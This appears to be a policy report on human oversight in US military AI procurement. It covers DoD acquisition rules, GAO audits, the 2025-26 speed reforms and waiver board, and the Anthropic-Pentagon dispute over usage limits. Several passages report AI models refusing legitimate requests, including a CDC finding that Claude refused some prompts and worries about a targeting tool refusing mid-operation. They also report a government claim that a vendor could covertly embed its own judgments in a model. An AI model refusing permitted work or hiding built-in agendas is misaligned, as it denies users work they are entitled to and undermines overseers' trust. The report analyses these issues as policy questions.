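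The flight-planning tool goes through the same review and has no oversight plan either, but Lugo and Davis judged the existing guidance sufficient for it because the person checking its routes has a much simpler job. A mission planner who doubts a route can check the fuel against the aircraft's weight and the weather. The same inputs produce the same route, so engineers can reproduce an error and fix it. Ordinary documents on usability and verification cover that kind of checking. A targeting operator has no equivalent calculation to check. The targeting tool's proposals are probabilistic and may change after retraining, and the operator has to judge both the proposal and whether the tool is still operating within its limits.

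The two programmes also differ in their consequences, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of AI. A targeting tool that followed fixed rules would need a stop control too, and an AI system that sorts invoices might need less oversight than the flight planner. The gap may have as much to do with decisions about force as with machine learning. Anyone drafting a new rule has to decide whether it should apply to all AI or to all software that helps select targets.

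Timing is another difficulty. Before development, a custom tool may not exist in a form reviewers can try, so a review gate could cover only a design commitment and a plan to test it. When the department buys a nearly finished product, as with a Maven licence, reviewers could ask for a demonstration with an operator using it.

### How much weight the study can bear

One author did all the rating, because only that author had direct experience of defence acquisition. Without a second rater, it is unknown how often another expert would have drawn the line between explicit and partial differently. The cases are invented, so they cannot show how many real programmes leave oversight out. The study also stops at the end of planning. A programme could omit a stop control from its plans and add it after users complain about an early release. The pathway's regular releases and yearly user assessments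 make such additions fairly easy.

Lugo and Davis do not examine real contracts, leaving the comparison with contracts and solicitations to future work. Their evidence is therefore relevant to whether the instructions reach programmes, but is of little help in judging whether they reach suppliers.

The department has changed some of its rules since November 2025, but apparently not Instruction 5000.87, on which the oversight finding mainly depends.

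Lugo and Davis's omissions are a bigger problem. Their list leaves out Directive 3000.09, which requires readable interfaces and clear deactivation procedures even for semi-autonomous weapons. It also leaves out a December 2024 manual with procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024). Department staff have to follow the manual, so AI testing has a firmer basis than guidance alone. The list does include the human systems integration (HSI) instruction, but the oversight assessment never discusses it.

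Defenders of the present rules can also point to the testing instruction, in which DoD (2020) says that test planning will include operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment, to collect data on how people and the system interact. The test strategy is one of the five documents that the decision authority checks at the review gate. A programme that follows the instruction must therefore have planned tests with operators before it can start development.

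These omissions weaken the warning that a targeting tool could reach a unit without any rule requiring an override more than they weaken the finding about the review gate. Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its senior review, and the testing instruction does not guarantee that anyone will test the stop control. Having an operator run a normal mission from end to end will show whether the screen is readable, but someone has to write a scenario in which the tool goes wrong to test whether the operator can stop it in time.

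### Why human factors policy fails in practice

Ratanaphruks, a human factors researcher at a consultancy that serves defence contractors, argues that even clear human systems integration (HSI) policy has limited impact on what companies build until someone translates it into enforceable requirements, incentives, resources and delivery dates. The department has had HSI policies for a long time, yet users still report that software is hard to use, and some have turned to commercial tools alongside the official ones. Ratanaphruks gives three likely reasons.

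If a contract doesn't request work on users' needs, bidders competing on price may leave it out. Ratanaphruks says this is most likely when the design is prefabricated, already exists as a prototype or comes from a commercial product, which is true of much of the AI that the department now prefers to buy. Human systems integration (HSI) is also often missing from a programme's key performance parameters, the critical measures that the department uses to develop a capability. If a tool's detection range is a key parameter but the readability of its screen isn't, it is easier to save money on the screen.

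Some programmes get user feedback too seldom because they consider users' needs mainly at milestone reviews, which may be far apart. Software developers work in cycles of a few weeks, so by the time reviewers learn that operators misread a warning, the developers may have built several more features around it. MANPRINT, the Army's formal human systems integration programme, works with only some acquisition programmes.

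**Human factors staff have little influence on design at traditional defence contractors.** They usually belong to a systems or safety department and check compliance. Designers at commercial software firms, where usability helps to sell the product, work beside developers throughout. A specialist who first sees a screen when it is nearly finished can report its faults, but by then the firm has already paid for the design.

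Ratanaphruks takes these explanations from earlier work, most of it published between 2016 and 2021, and does not test them separately. The study's own scoring of ten programmes can show associations but not what caused a poor result. The age of the evidence matters most for feedback, because much of that evidence describes programmes from before the Software Acquisition Pathway. The pathway now requires a user agreement and frequent releases, so slow feedback is probably a smaller problem for the targeting tool than for a new aircraft. The point about contracts is less dated, because an other transaction contains few protections that an official did not think to negotiate.

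A determined manager can overcome all three problems. When the Army modernised its artillery command software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, it held regular sessions with soldiers in each development cycle and used their comments to decide what to change. Ratanaphruks concludes that the project manager often determines whether human factors work happens. Someone who thinks the present instructions are adequate could cite the artillery software as proof that they work under a good manager. But this dependence on the manager is also a fair argument for a firmer requirement, because the soldiers who will rely on a system do not choose who manages it.

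### What auditors found in real purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined contracts, which the Purdue study left for later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at four agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. Four of the purchases were military, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven, which finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess and therefore closely resembles the invented tool.

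Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. The early contracts lacked the necessary AI requirements, so officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables the project relied on. Later contracts have defined these requirements more fully, and officials are adding metrics and standards for model performance before they award the next contracts.

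This is good evidence that an important AI programme can start with a weak contract. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the requirements GAO describes concern the model and the vendor's deliveries, not the operator's controls. Maven's officials fixed the contracts without waiting for a new rule, but other offices had no reliable way to learn from this. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, and officials at every agency GAO selected said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. They wanted contract terms that their agencies had already vetted. The Department of Defense agreed to require staff to collect lessons, including good contract clauses.

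The department had promised such terms years earlier. The Responsible AI Pathway of June 2022 called for an acquisition toolkit with standard language for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI systems, and clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. In September 2025 the toolkit was reportedly still under development.

General guidance on buying AI has been slow as well. In June 2023 GAO reported that the department had issued no department-wide guidance and had no timeline for issuing any. GAO recommended that the department write some, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each produce their own. In August 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, though it considered the one to the department partly addressed. The services had tied their guidance to documents due from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), so a delay there delayed theirs too. GAO's latest progress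 notes date from 2025, and the services may have done more since.

Neither audit shows that programmes neglect human oversight. GAO grouped the agencies' difficulties into six areas: access to experts, rights to data and intellectual property, slow procedures, requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost. Oversight is not among them, perhaps because officials found it easy or did not regard it as something to put in a contract.

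Evidence from weapons programmes is mixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and asking users for feedback throughout development. The Software Acquisition Pathway did comparatively well, partly because of its user agreements and repeated testing. Policies for the major capability and middle tier pathways, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked these practices. GAO also found no evidence in documents from eight programmes that they had followed these practices. At nearly half of them, officials had not consulted testers while writing the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation, which earlier contract terms might have avoided.

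Other programmes do consult users. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reported that the B-52 bomber's engine replacement programme was collecting user feedback, although it had started none of the other leading practices on GAO's scorecard. Aircrew and maintainers comment on the software every few months, and the programme has used their comments in the design. The scorecard for the B-52's new radar shows the same pattern. So a gap in policy does not always stop programmes from consulting users, at least on cockpit displays, where aircrew can readily point out what is wrong. They may have more trouble noticing that an AI model has begun to miss a certain kind of target.

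### Whether an AI sub-path would add control

Instruction 5000.87 divides the Software Acquisition Pathway into one sub-path for applications and another for software embedded in weapons and other equipment. Lugo and Davis propose a further sub-path for AI, which would require specific content in the plans that programmes already write. A data annex would set out expectations for training and evaluation datasets. The product support strategy would state what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new authorisation. Programmes would also have to cover human oversight and keep a record linking data versions to the model in each release. Lugo and Davis want the department to review lessons from past programmes at set points on the pathway, so that one office's solution can become standard.

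Their best argument for mandatory content is that a programme office needs to know what to ask for. A manager who has never bought AI may not think of a retraining trigger or a control that suspends one class of targets, and will probably accept whatever the contractor offers. A required heading prompts the manager to consider such terms while changes are still easy to make. Maven's early contracts suggest that this ignorance is common enough to be worth correcting.

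HSI's history suggests that an oversight plan could become paperwork that has little effect on the design. Ratanaphruks describes how the older acquisition process tended to treat human factors as documentation to be assessed at reviews, or as an afterthought, while the design went ahead. A busy manager could likewise write that the operator retains final authority at all times, copy the sentence into the next programme's plan and pass both reviews.

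Whether the sub-path added control would depend largely on whether reviewers could reject a bad plan. The proposal is specific about data but gives little detail on what the oversight content should contain. For the targeting tool, a reviewer could reject a plan that did not state who may suspend a class of targets or how soon the suspension takes effect. A reviewer could also reject a release after watching an operator fail to find the suspension control. These requirements are modest but hard to meet with boilerplate.

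A pass mark for how well people and an AI system work together is harder to set. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing, lists as a challenge that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". If the sub-path demanded a teaming score now, programmes would supply numbers that few reviewers could interpret. Still, DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for tests of human-machine teaming and of calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on the system about as much as its performance justifies, and describes such testing as critical to avoiding costly rework. The sub-path could begin by requiring working controls and a test with planted errors, and add pass marks once testers have better measures.

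Someone also has to read the plan and know enough to object. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said limited access to technical experts made it harder to buy AI. The core programme team in the Purdue scenario has no human factors specialist. A decision authority with many programmes, a delivery deadline and no expert advice will probably review the plan only as a formality.

The sub-path would also miss a good deal of military AI. GAO reports that weapons programmes increasingly use modern software methods outside the Software Acquisition Pathway. The B-52 engine programme, for example, develops software in short cycles on the major capability pathway. Lugo and Davis cite the department's $13.4 billion budget for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026 to support their proposal, but they also report that drones and maritime systems are among the budget's main priorities. The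 department may well buy a drone's software with the drone, under whatever pathway and contract it uses for the drone. Lugo and Davis add that their findings may apply less to simpler AI services that the department buys for general use.

Finally, the contents of an oversight plan would still have to be written into the solicitation and the agreement. The targeting tool's contract could require the vendor to demonstrate the suspend control with operators from a real unit, and could let the department refuse any later release in which the control no longer works. The proposed sub-path would make it more likely that a programme office had such terms ready to negotiate, but the vendor would still have to accept them.

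## The view that oversight rules delay fielding and should be cut

Lugo and Davis want the department to add required content to a programme's plans, but since 2025 the department's leaders have moved in the opposite direction. These leaders argue that troops already wait too long for useful software, that each extra document or review lengthens the wait, and that people who use a tool in the field learn more about it than officials who read about it. On this view, the best procurement rules for the targeting tool's operators would get it to them early and let the programme office improve it often.

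### The argument for speed

In the Department of War (2026) memo on AI strategy, dated 9 January, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which could mean that a model does what its users intend or just that the offices involved agree. Either way, he is weighing the risk of delay, which reviews tend to neglect because officials may have to answer for approving a faulty tool but are rarely linked to casualties that result from holding up a good one.

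Delay also makes software obsolete. Commercial AI models improve within months, so a unit that waits two years for reviews may receive a model that its developer has already replaced several times. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. In its November 2025 Acquisition Transformation Strategy, the Pentagon prefers equipment that arrives sooner, even if it does not meet every requirement.

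The argument about learning concerns operators most. Before anyone has used the targeting tool, a reviewer can only guess what its crew will need. The reviewer might require a button for rejecting a target within thirty seconds, but the crew might find in its first week that the main problem is old images that look new. Hegseth calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

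These are good reasons to shorten a slow process, but neither the strategy nor the AI memo names human systems integration (HSI) or human oversight as a cause of delay. They mainly criticise requirements documents, layers of approval, security authorisations and testing. The rules on operators are at risk mostly because they are part of the same system.

### What each text cuts and keeps

Four texts implement most of this policy. The Department of War's memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) came out with the Acquisition Transformation Strategy on 7 November 2025. Hegseth's AI memo followed in January 2026, and President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 in June. The table's description of NSPM-11 is based on the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

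| Text | What it removes or shortens | Who may waive or decide | What it keeps or adds for users and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements memo | The joint requirements system, JCIDS; joint approval of a service's requirements, except where the law demands it | Each service; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs for joint requirements | Combatant commands can still submit needs; experiments with new equipment |
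| Acquisition Transformation Strategy | Advisory boards for the middle tier pathway; long studies of alternatives; central test oversight of most programmes; some milestone reviews | Approvals move to lower levels; portfolio executives can trade away requirements within limits | User feedback counts when the department evaluates products and renews contracts |
| AI strategy memo | Any non-statutory requirement that a new board chooses to waive | The Barrier Removal Board | Operator feedback within days; criteria for experiments |
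| NSPM-11 | President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security | The fact sheet names no new waiver | Controllable systems; accountable commanders; a new directive on autonomous weapons |

The Joint Staff used the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to check what the services wanted to buy. Under the requirements memo, it has 15 days and one round of comments to deal with the few documents that still need joint approval, and it returns the rest without action. The memo also bars anyone carrying out the reform from adding review layers that could slow fielding. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, welcomed the change and wrote that anything standing in the way of timely delivery "has to go". Palantir sells to the department, so he has close knowledge of slow purchases and a commercial interest in speeding them up.

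For the targeting tool, the change would usually leave the needs statement to a single service. The memo requires nothing about operators, training or oversight, so the service may include or omit them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quotes a service official who thought the department could now move much faster but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

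Much of the Acquisition Transformation Strategy is a plan to rewrite other documents. For instance, the department intends to examine milestone and gate reviews on every pathway for ones to cut. It also plans to replace much of the analysis of alternatives, a study of different ways to meet a need, with trials of existing products and competing prototypes. If the programme office brings in a crew, a trial could suit operators better than a study, because the crew can try two screens side by side.

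The Pentagon also plans to have programme leaders supervise and rate the technical specialists who support them. It says some specialists with too little expertise have used their authority in ways that caused delays and cost overruns. The change would bring experts into the design earlier, which Ratanaphruks found to be rare for human factors staff at traditional contractors. But programme leaders would then rate specialists whose findings could threaten the leaders' own deadlines, such as a finding that operators cannot find the stop control.

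The strategy contains no passage on HSI or on human judgment over the use of force. Its training plans cover the people who buy weapons but not those who use them.

### How far the waiver power reaches

Hegseth's AI memo goes further than the November texts by directing the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the board sends these obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

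Nearly everything the department has written about operators is non-statutory, including the HSI instruction, the testing instruction's scenarios with operators and the principle that people must be able to disengage an AI system. Section 902 is a statute, but it binds only the Secretary. The board could therefore excuse the targeting tool from most of the rules that defenders of the existing instructions rely on without breaking any law that specifically protects operators.

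It is less clear whether the board can waive Directive 3000.09. The directive itself lets the deputy secretary waive only the senior review. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the directive, and so doesn't exempt it from the board's power. A lawyer could argue that the directive's narrower rule still applies, but a programme manager in a hurry has an incentive to ask the board for a waiver anyway.

The memo sets no test for granting a waiver. It doesn't require the board to consult the unit that will use the system, to record its reasons or to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether the board has waived a requirement about operators.

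### What the reforms offer operators

Operators do gain something from the AI memo. Each of its seven "pace-setting projects" had to have a first demonstration within six months, carried out by the users who would take it over. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each service chief and combatant commander also had to name an official to develop tactics and AI tools together. A crew that can influence tactics may get a better division of work between people and software than one given a finished product.

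The Department of War will judge projects by how fast they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and the last two measures will largely determine future funding. A crew that approves every recommendation within seconds would score very well on use. The measure of mission impact could correct for this if it included wrong strikes and missed launchers as well as successful strikes, but Hegseth left the details to the department's AI office. The memo has no passage on human control of force.

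NSPM-11 puts more emphasis on control. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Its first aim is to get more AI into use, but the White House also lists the aim that fielded systems should be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability through the chain of command. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says in its summary that the memorandum calls for rigorous testing throughout. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main headings, including assurance and accountability, to become contract requirements. If so, NSPM-11 could add more oversight requirements to contracts than the older instructions did.

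However, a commander can be fully accountable for a strike even if the crew had no way to suspend attacks on that class of target. The term "controllable" could cover the ability to do so, but someone still has to define that ability as a feature that a tester can check.

The president also wants agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on without prior approval. This is partly meant to keep vendors from switching off a tool during a war, but it could also help operators, because the programme office could check before each update whether the model's errors had changed and warn the crews. That check conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day target. An office that takes a new model every month must test it, revise the training and brief every crew within that month, or approve the model without doing so.

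### Tillipman's objection

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, disagrees that governance and speed are simply opposed. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that as the government removes the rules that supply default procedures, more depends on the terms the parties negotiate. In separate commentary on the AI memo, she argues that the memo turns governance from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. She warns that the power to waive rules is growing while the acquisition workforce that must use it well is shrinking.

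Deciding whether to waive a rule takes skill. Suppose the targeting tool's manager asks the board to skip a three-month trial with operators. To decide sensibly, the board has to know which errors the trial would probably reveal, whether the first units could find them safely instead, and how quickly the developer could fix them. Officials can apply a fixed rule without that analysis, even if none of them understands its purpose. Once the rule becomes optional, the department needs people who do understand it, and most posts in its Responsible AI division were empty early in 2026.

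Tillipman extends her objection to the memo's new criteria, pointing out that contracting officers have no method for judging "model objectivity". Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks, which might provide one. But the memo does not require an equivalent measure of whether an operator can understand or stop the model, so if staff are short, they will probably spend their time on objectivity because it has a measure.

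She predicts a risk but does not identify a military AI system that failed because of a waiver. Her argument also depends on what the board chooses to waive. A board that waived duplicate security paperwork but kept operator trials would do little harm, even with a small staff.

### Admiral Bradley on lethal decisions

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

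Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) gives a fuller account of the speech. Bradley said that the person who decides to use lethal force must trust that it will comply with the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He said new tools would change how his forces fight, as the machine gun and the cruise missile had, but there would "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence". He said that very few battlefield systems, if any, yet use true AI "at the edge", meaning on the weapon or device itself.

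This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons. Bradley did not explain where in the loop the person must be. If AI may determine the targets, the person might approve each strike, or might only decide to launch a weapon that then chooses among targets in an area. Approving each strike requires a targeting tool with a display that lets the operator examine each target. Launching a weapon that chooses among targets requires reliable limits on area and time, and a commander who knows how the weapon behaves within them.

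Bradley wanted to keep the current trials and standards for validating new technology, and to have operators who understand the software they use. He was not asking for new procurement rules. He and Hegseth therefore differ most clearly on testing, which Hegseth lists in his AI memo among the "blockers" to eliminate. They may be closer on human control. Hegseth insists that the military be free to use AI in any lawful way, but he does not call for taking people out of decisions to strike in either his memo or the remarks that AP reports.

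### The reformers' reply

An anonymous Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's remarks, told AP that the department's efforts focus on "functional battlefield tools" that help troops identify targets and strike them sooner. Melissa Johnson, who runs acquisition for Bradley's command, said AI should reduce the mental workload of mundane tasks and that its purpose was "not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it". Reformers can fairly say that automating routine work gives an overloaded operator more time to think, but the operator still has ninety seconds for each target if the command uses the saved time to process more of them.

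They can also point to the military's caution and to early results. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that the military is more cautious about new technology than people think, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths as well as to win. Her centre's case study found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. That result is impressive, but it measures efficiency and doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the smaller staff caught.

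Reformers can argue that the staff shortage Tillipman cites supports their case. If experts are scarce, the department should not have them read documents for low-risk software, and a board that clears those cases frees them to work on the targeting tool. The Pentagon says it makes decisions based on risk and criticises a "compliance-based, checklist mentality" in parts of the services. The AI memo orders faster hiring of technical talent, and NSPM-11 creates a reserve of outside AI experts. These measures would answer much of Tillipman's objection if the new people arrived before waivers were granted and some of them knew how operators work with machines, but the memo does not require the board to wait for them.

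Perhaps the reformers' best reply is that the old rules did not protect operators very well, since the gaps found by GAO and by Lugo and Davis predate the cuts. Operators lose little when a review that never examined the stop control is removed. This supports cutting reviews that achieve nothing, but not a general power to waive requirements that work. Developers can meet a requirement for a working stop control in little time if they include one from the first release, and Hegseth could bar the board from waiving that requirement without giving up his case for speed.

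## The view that Congress should set limits that contracts cannot

If Hegseth signed a memo protecting the operator's stop control, a later Secretary could rescind it. A contract is not much more durable, since the parties can agree to amend it. Some critics therefore want Congress to decide what the military may do with AI, especially in lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. Tillipman argued for this in March 2026, less than two weeks after the department broke with one leading AI company and reached an agreement with another.

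### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract" because agreements with individual vendors increasingly supply rules on military AI that would otherwise come from statutes or regulations. She considers this inadequate for several reasons.

A contract binds only the parties that signed it. If one vendor rules out a use, the department can look for another that allows it, and neither negotiation has to be public. The terms also may not apply when people use the model through another company's product. Anthropic's AI model Claude, for example, reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven. In such cases, a commercial agreement between the two companies may determine what the developer can enforce. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the campaign against Iran.

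Under a contract that permits any lawful use, government officials also decide at the time what is lawful and act on their decision. A vendor may agree with their reading of the Fourth Amendment today, but it has no say if that reading changes.

Contract remedies usually come after the disputed use has happened. Under a standard contract, the government can order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A company that objects normally has to keep working and bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim may win it money months or years later but will not stop the use it objected to. If the company has the right to end the agreement, doing so withdraws the model from everyone, including units that use it properly. In wartime, the company may be unable to withdraw the model at all. The *Post* reported that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that the administration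 would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Other transactions leave still more to negotiation. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover them, so the company has a disputes process, a right to terminate or a remedy only if it negotiated one. Anthropic's direct agreement with the department was an other transaction, a two-year prototype deal from July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

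Suppose the targeting tool's agreement limits it to military vehicles, and a unit begins using it to track individual people. The vendor may never find out. If it does, it can invoke any disputes clause it negotiated, but the operators cannot, because they are not parties to the agreement. A sergeant who thinks the tool is unfit for tracking people has to rely on the chain of command.

### The break with Anthropic

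Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026 gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's policy. The department had already been pressing Anthropic to accept this term. In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

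Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its policy for the department from the beginning. That policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Anthropic was not refusing military work in general.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation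 and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

### OpenAI's agreement and amendments

Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, negotiated in a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was "rushed". Tillipman could analyse only the parts OpenAI had disclosed. The company did not say whether it had signed an "other transaction" agreement, a standard contract or a commercial agreement with another supplier, so outsiders could not tell which remedies OpenAI had.

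The disclosed terms permit any lawful use and refer to existing law and department policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence. OpenAI says the references are to laws and policies "as they exist today". After protests from users and AI company employees, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. Under one, the department will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

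Tillipman doubts that the surveillance amendment restricts as much as it appears to. The word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that the system produces while doing something else. The ban also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could make it depend on how the Pentagon interprets those laws.

She sees more promise in what OpenAI calls its safety stack. OpenAI says it runs the models only in the cloud, controls access to them, can update the classifiers (software that detects prohibited uses), and involves its own staff with security clearances. Unlike a claim for damages, a technical block could prevent a use before it happens. But the disclosed terms do not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks something lawful. Tillipman thinks the preference in Hegseth's memo for models without usage restrictions could cover technical safeguards as well as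 contract terms.

### The case against a vendor's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. His heated post contains a serious argument about democracy. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. A vendor that forbids a lawful use puts its judgment above that of officials who answer to the public. Many people may find the two restrictions reasonable, but another vendor might object to a particular war or ally.

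Contract limits can also be impractical in combat, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, declared in court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. An exception would also have loosened the restriction, but getting one would still have taken time.

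Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in a federal appeals court, described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

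That uncertainty would affect operators first. A crew whose tool refuses a request during an attack loses the use of part of its equipment without warning. To avoid this, the department needs to test every tool for refusals before fielding it, whoever made the model, and tell crews what it finds.

### The vendors' cases

Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably. This is like a crane maker limiting the load its crane can lift. The maker usually knows the product's weaknesses best, and a buyer who ignores the limit may hurt people. The department could reply that its own testers should set the limit, and that a limit written into a contract may stay in force after the model has improved.

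The surveillance restriction rests on a different argument. Anthropic believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law had not anticipated. That is a judgment about whether the law is adequate, which a supplier has less claim to make for the country than a judgment about whether its product works. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer questions of this sort.

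Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, so to update it Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for operations. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was only a promise by the customer.

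The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. Judge Rita Lin noted in her order that the government had not explained in the record why testing would miss this. Testing would not remove every risk of refusal, though. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. No one had acted in bad faith, but a similar refusal in a targeting tool could be dangerous.

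OpenAI chose to leave decisions about lawful use to the government while keeping some technical control. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", although the Pentagon would listen to their technical expertise. He hoped good models would persuade the government to tolerate a safety stack that annoyed it. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. A company that refuses the department's terms may lose its influence to a less careful one.

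Tillipman thought the government preferred OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation. Yet OpenAI, by its own description, kept more technical power to block a use than Anthropic had. Its contract gave up most of the right to refuse that Anthropic had claimed but could not enforce, while its software might still enforce part of that right.

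### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged them in different courts. The older statute lets him exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the company did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public statements. She also blocked the president's ban and the order to contractors, but confirmed that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

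The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its information systems created a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

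On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, but no ruling had emerged by early December.

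For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, while Lin's order blocks the wider bans. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department's chief information officer had ordered in early March that the removal be finished within 180 days, by about the start of September. The order does not prove that every unit met the deadline. News reports in the court record described the National Security Agency, part of the department, starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring. After the September ruling, lawyers were still advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

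Crews who relied on Claude will need new training for whichever model replaces it, and someone will have to plan and pay for that.

### What the terms give operators

The courts were deciding whether Hegseth could exclude a company that insisted on limiting the uses of its model. That question has little to do with whether a crew can supervise the model. Whether Anthropic or the government won, the targeting tool's operator could have only ninety seconds and a marker on a map, or an excellent display and six weeks of training.

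The disclosed terms deal almost entirely with permitted uses.

| Term | Limit on use | What it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | The law, as the government interprets it | Nothing specific |
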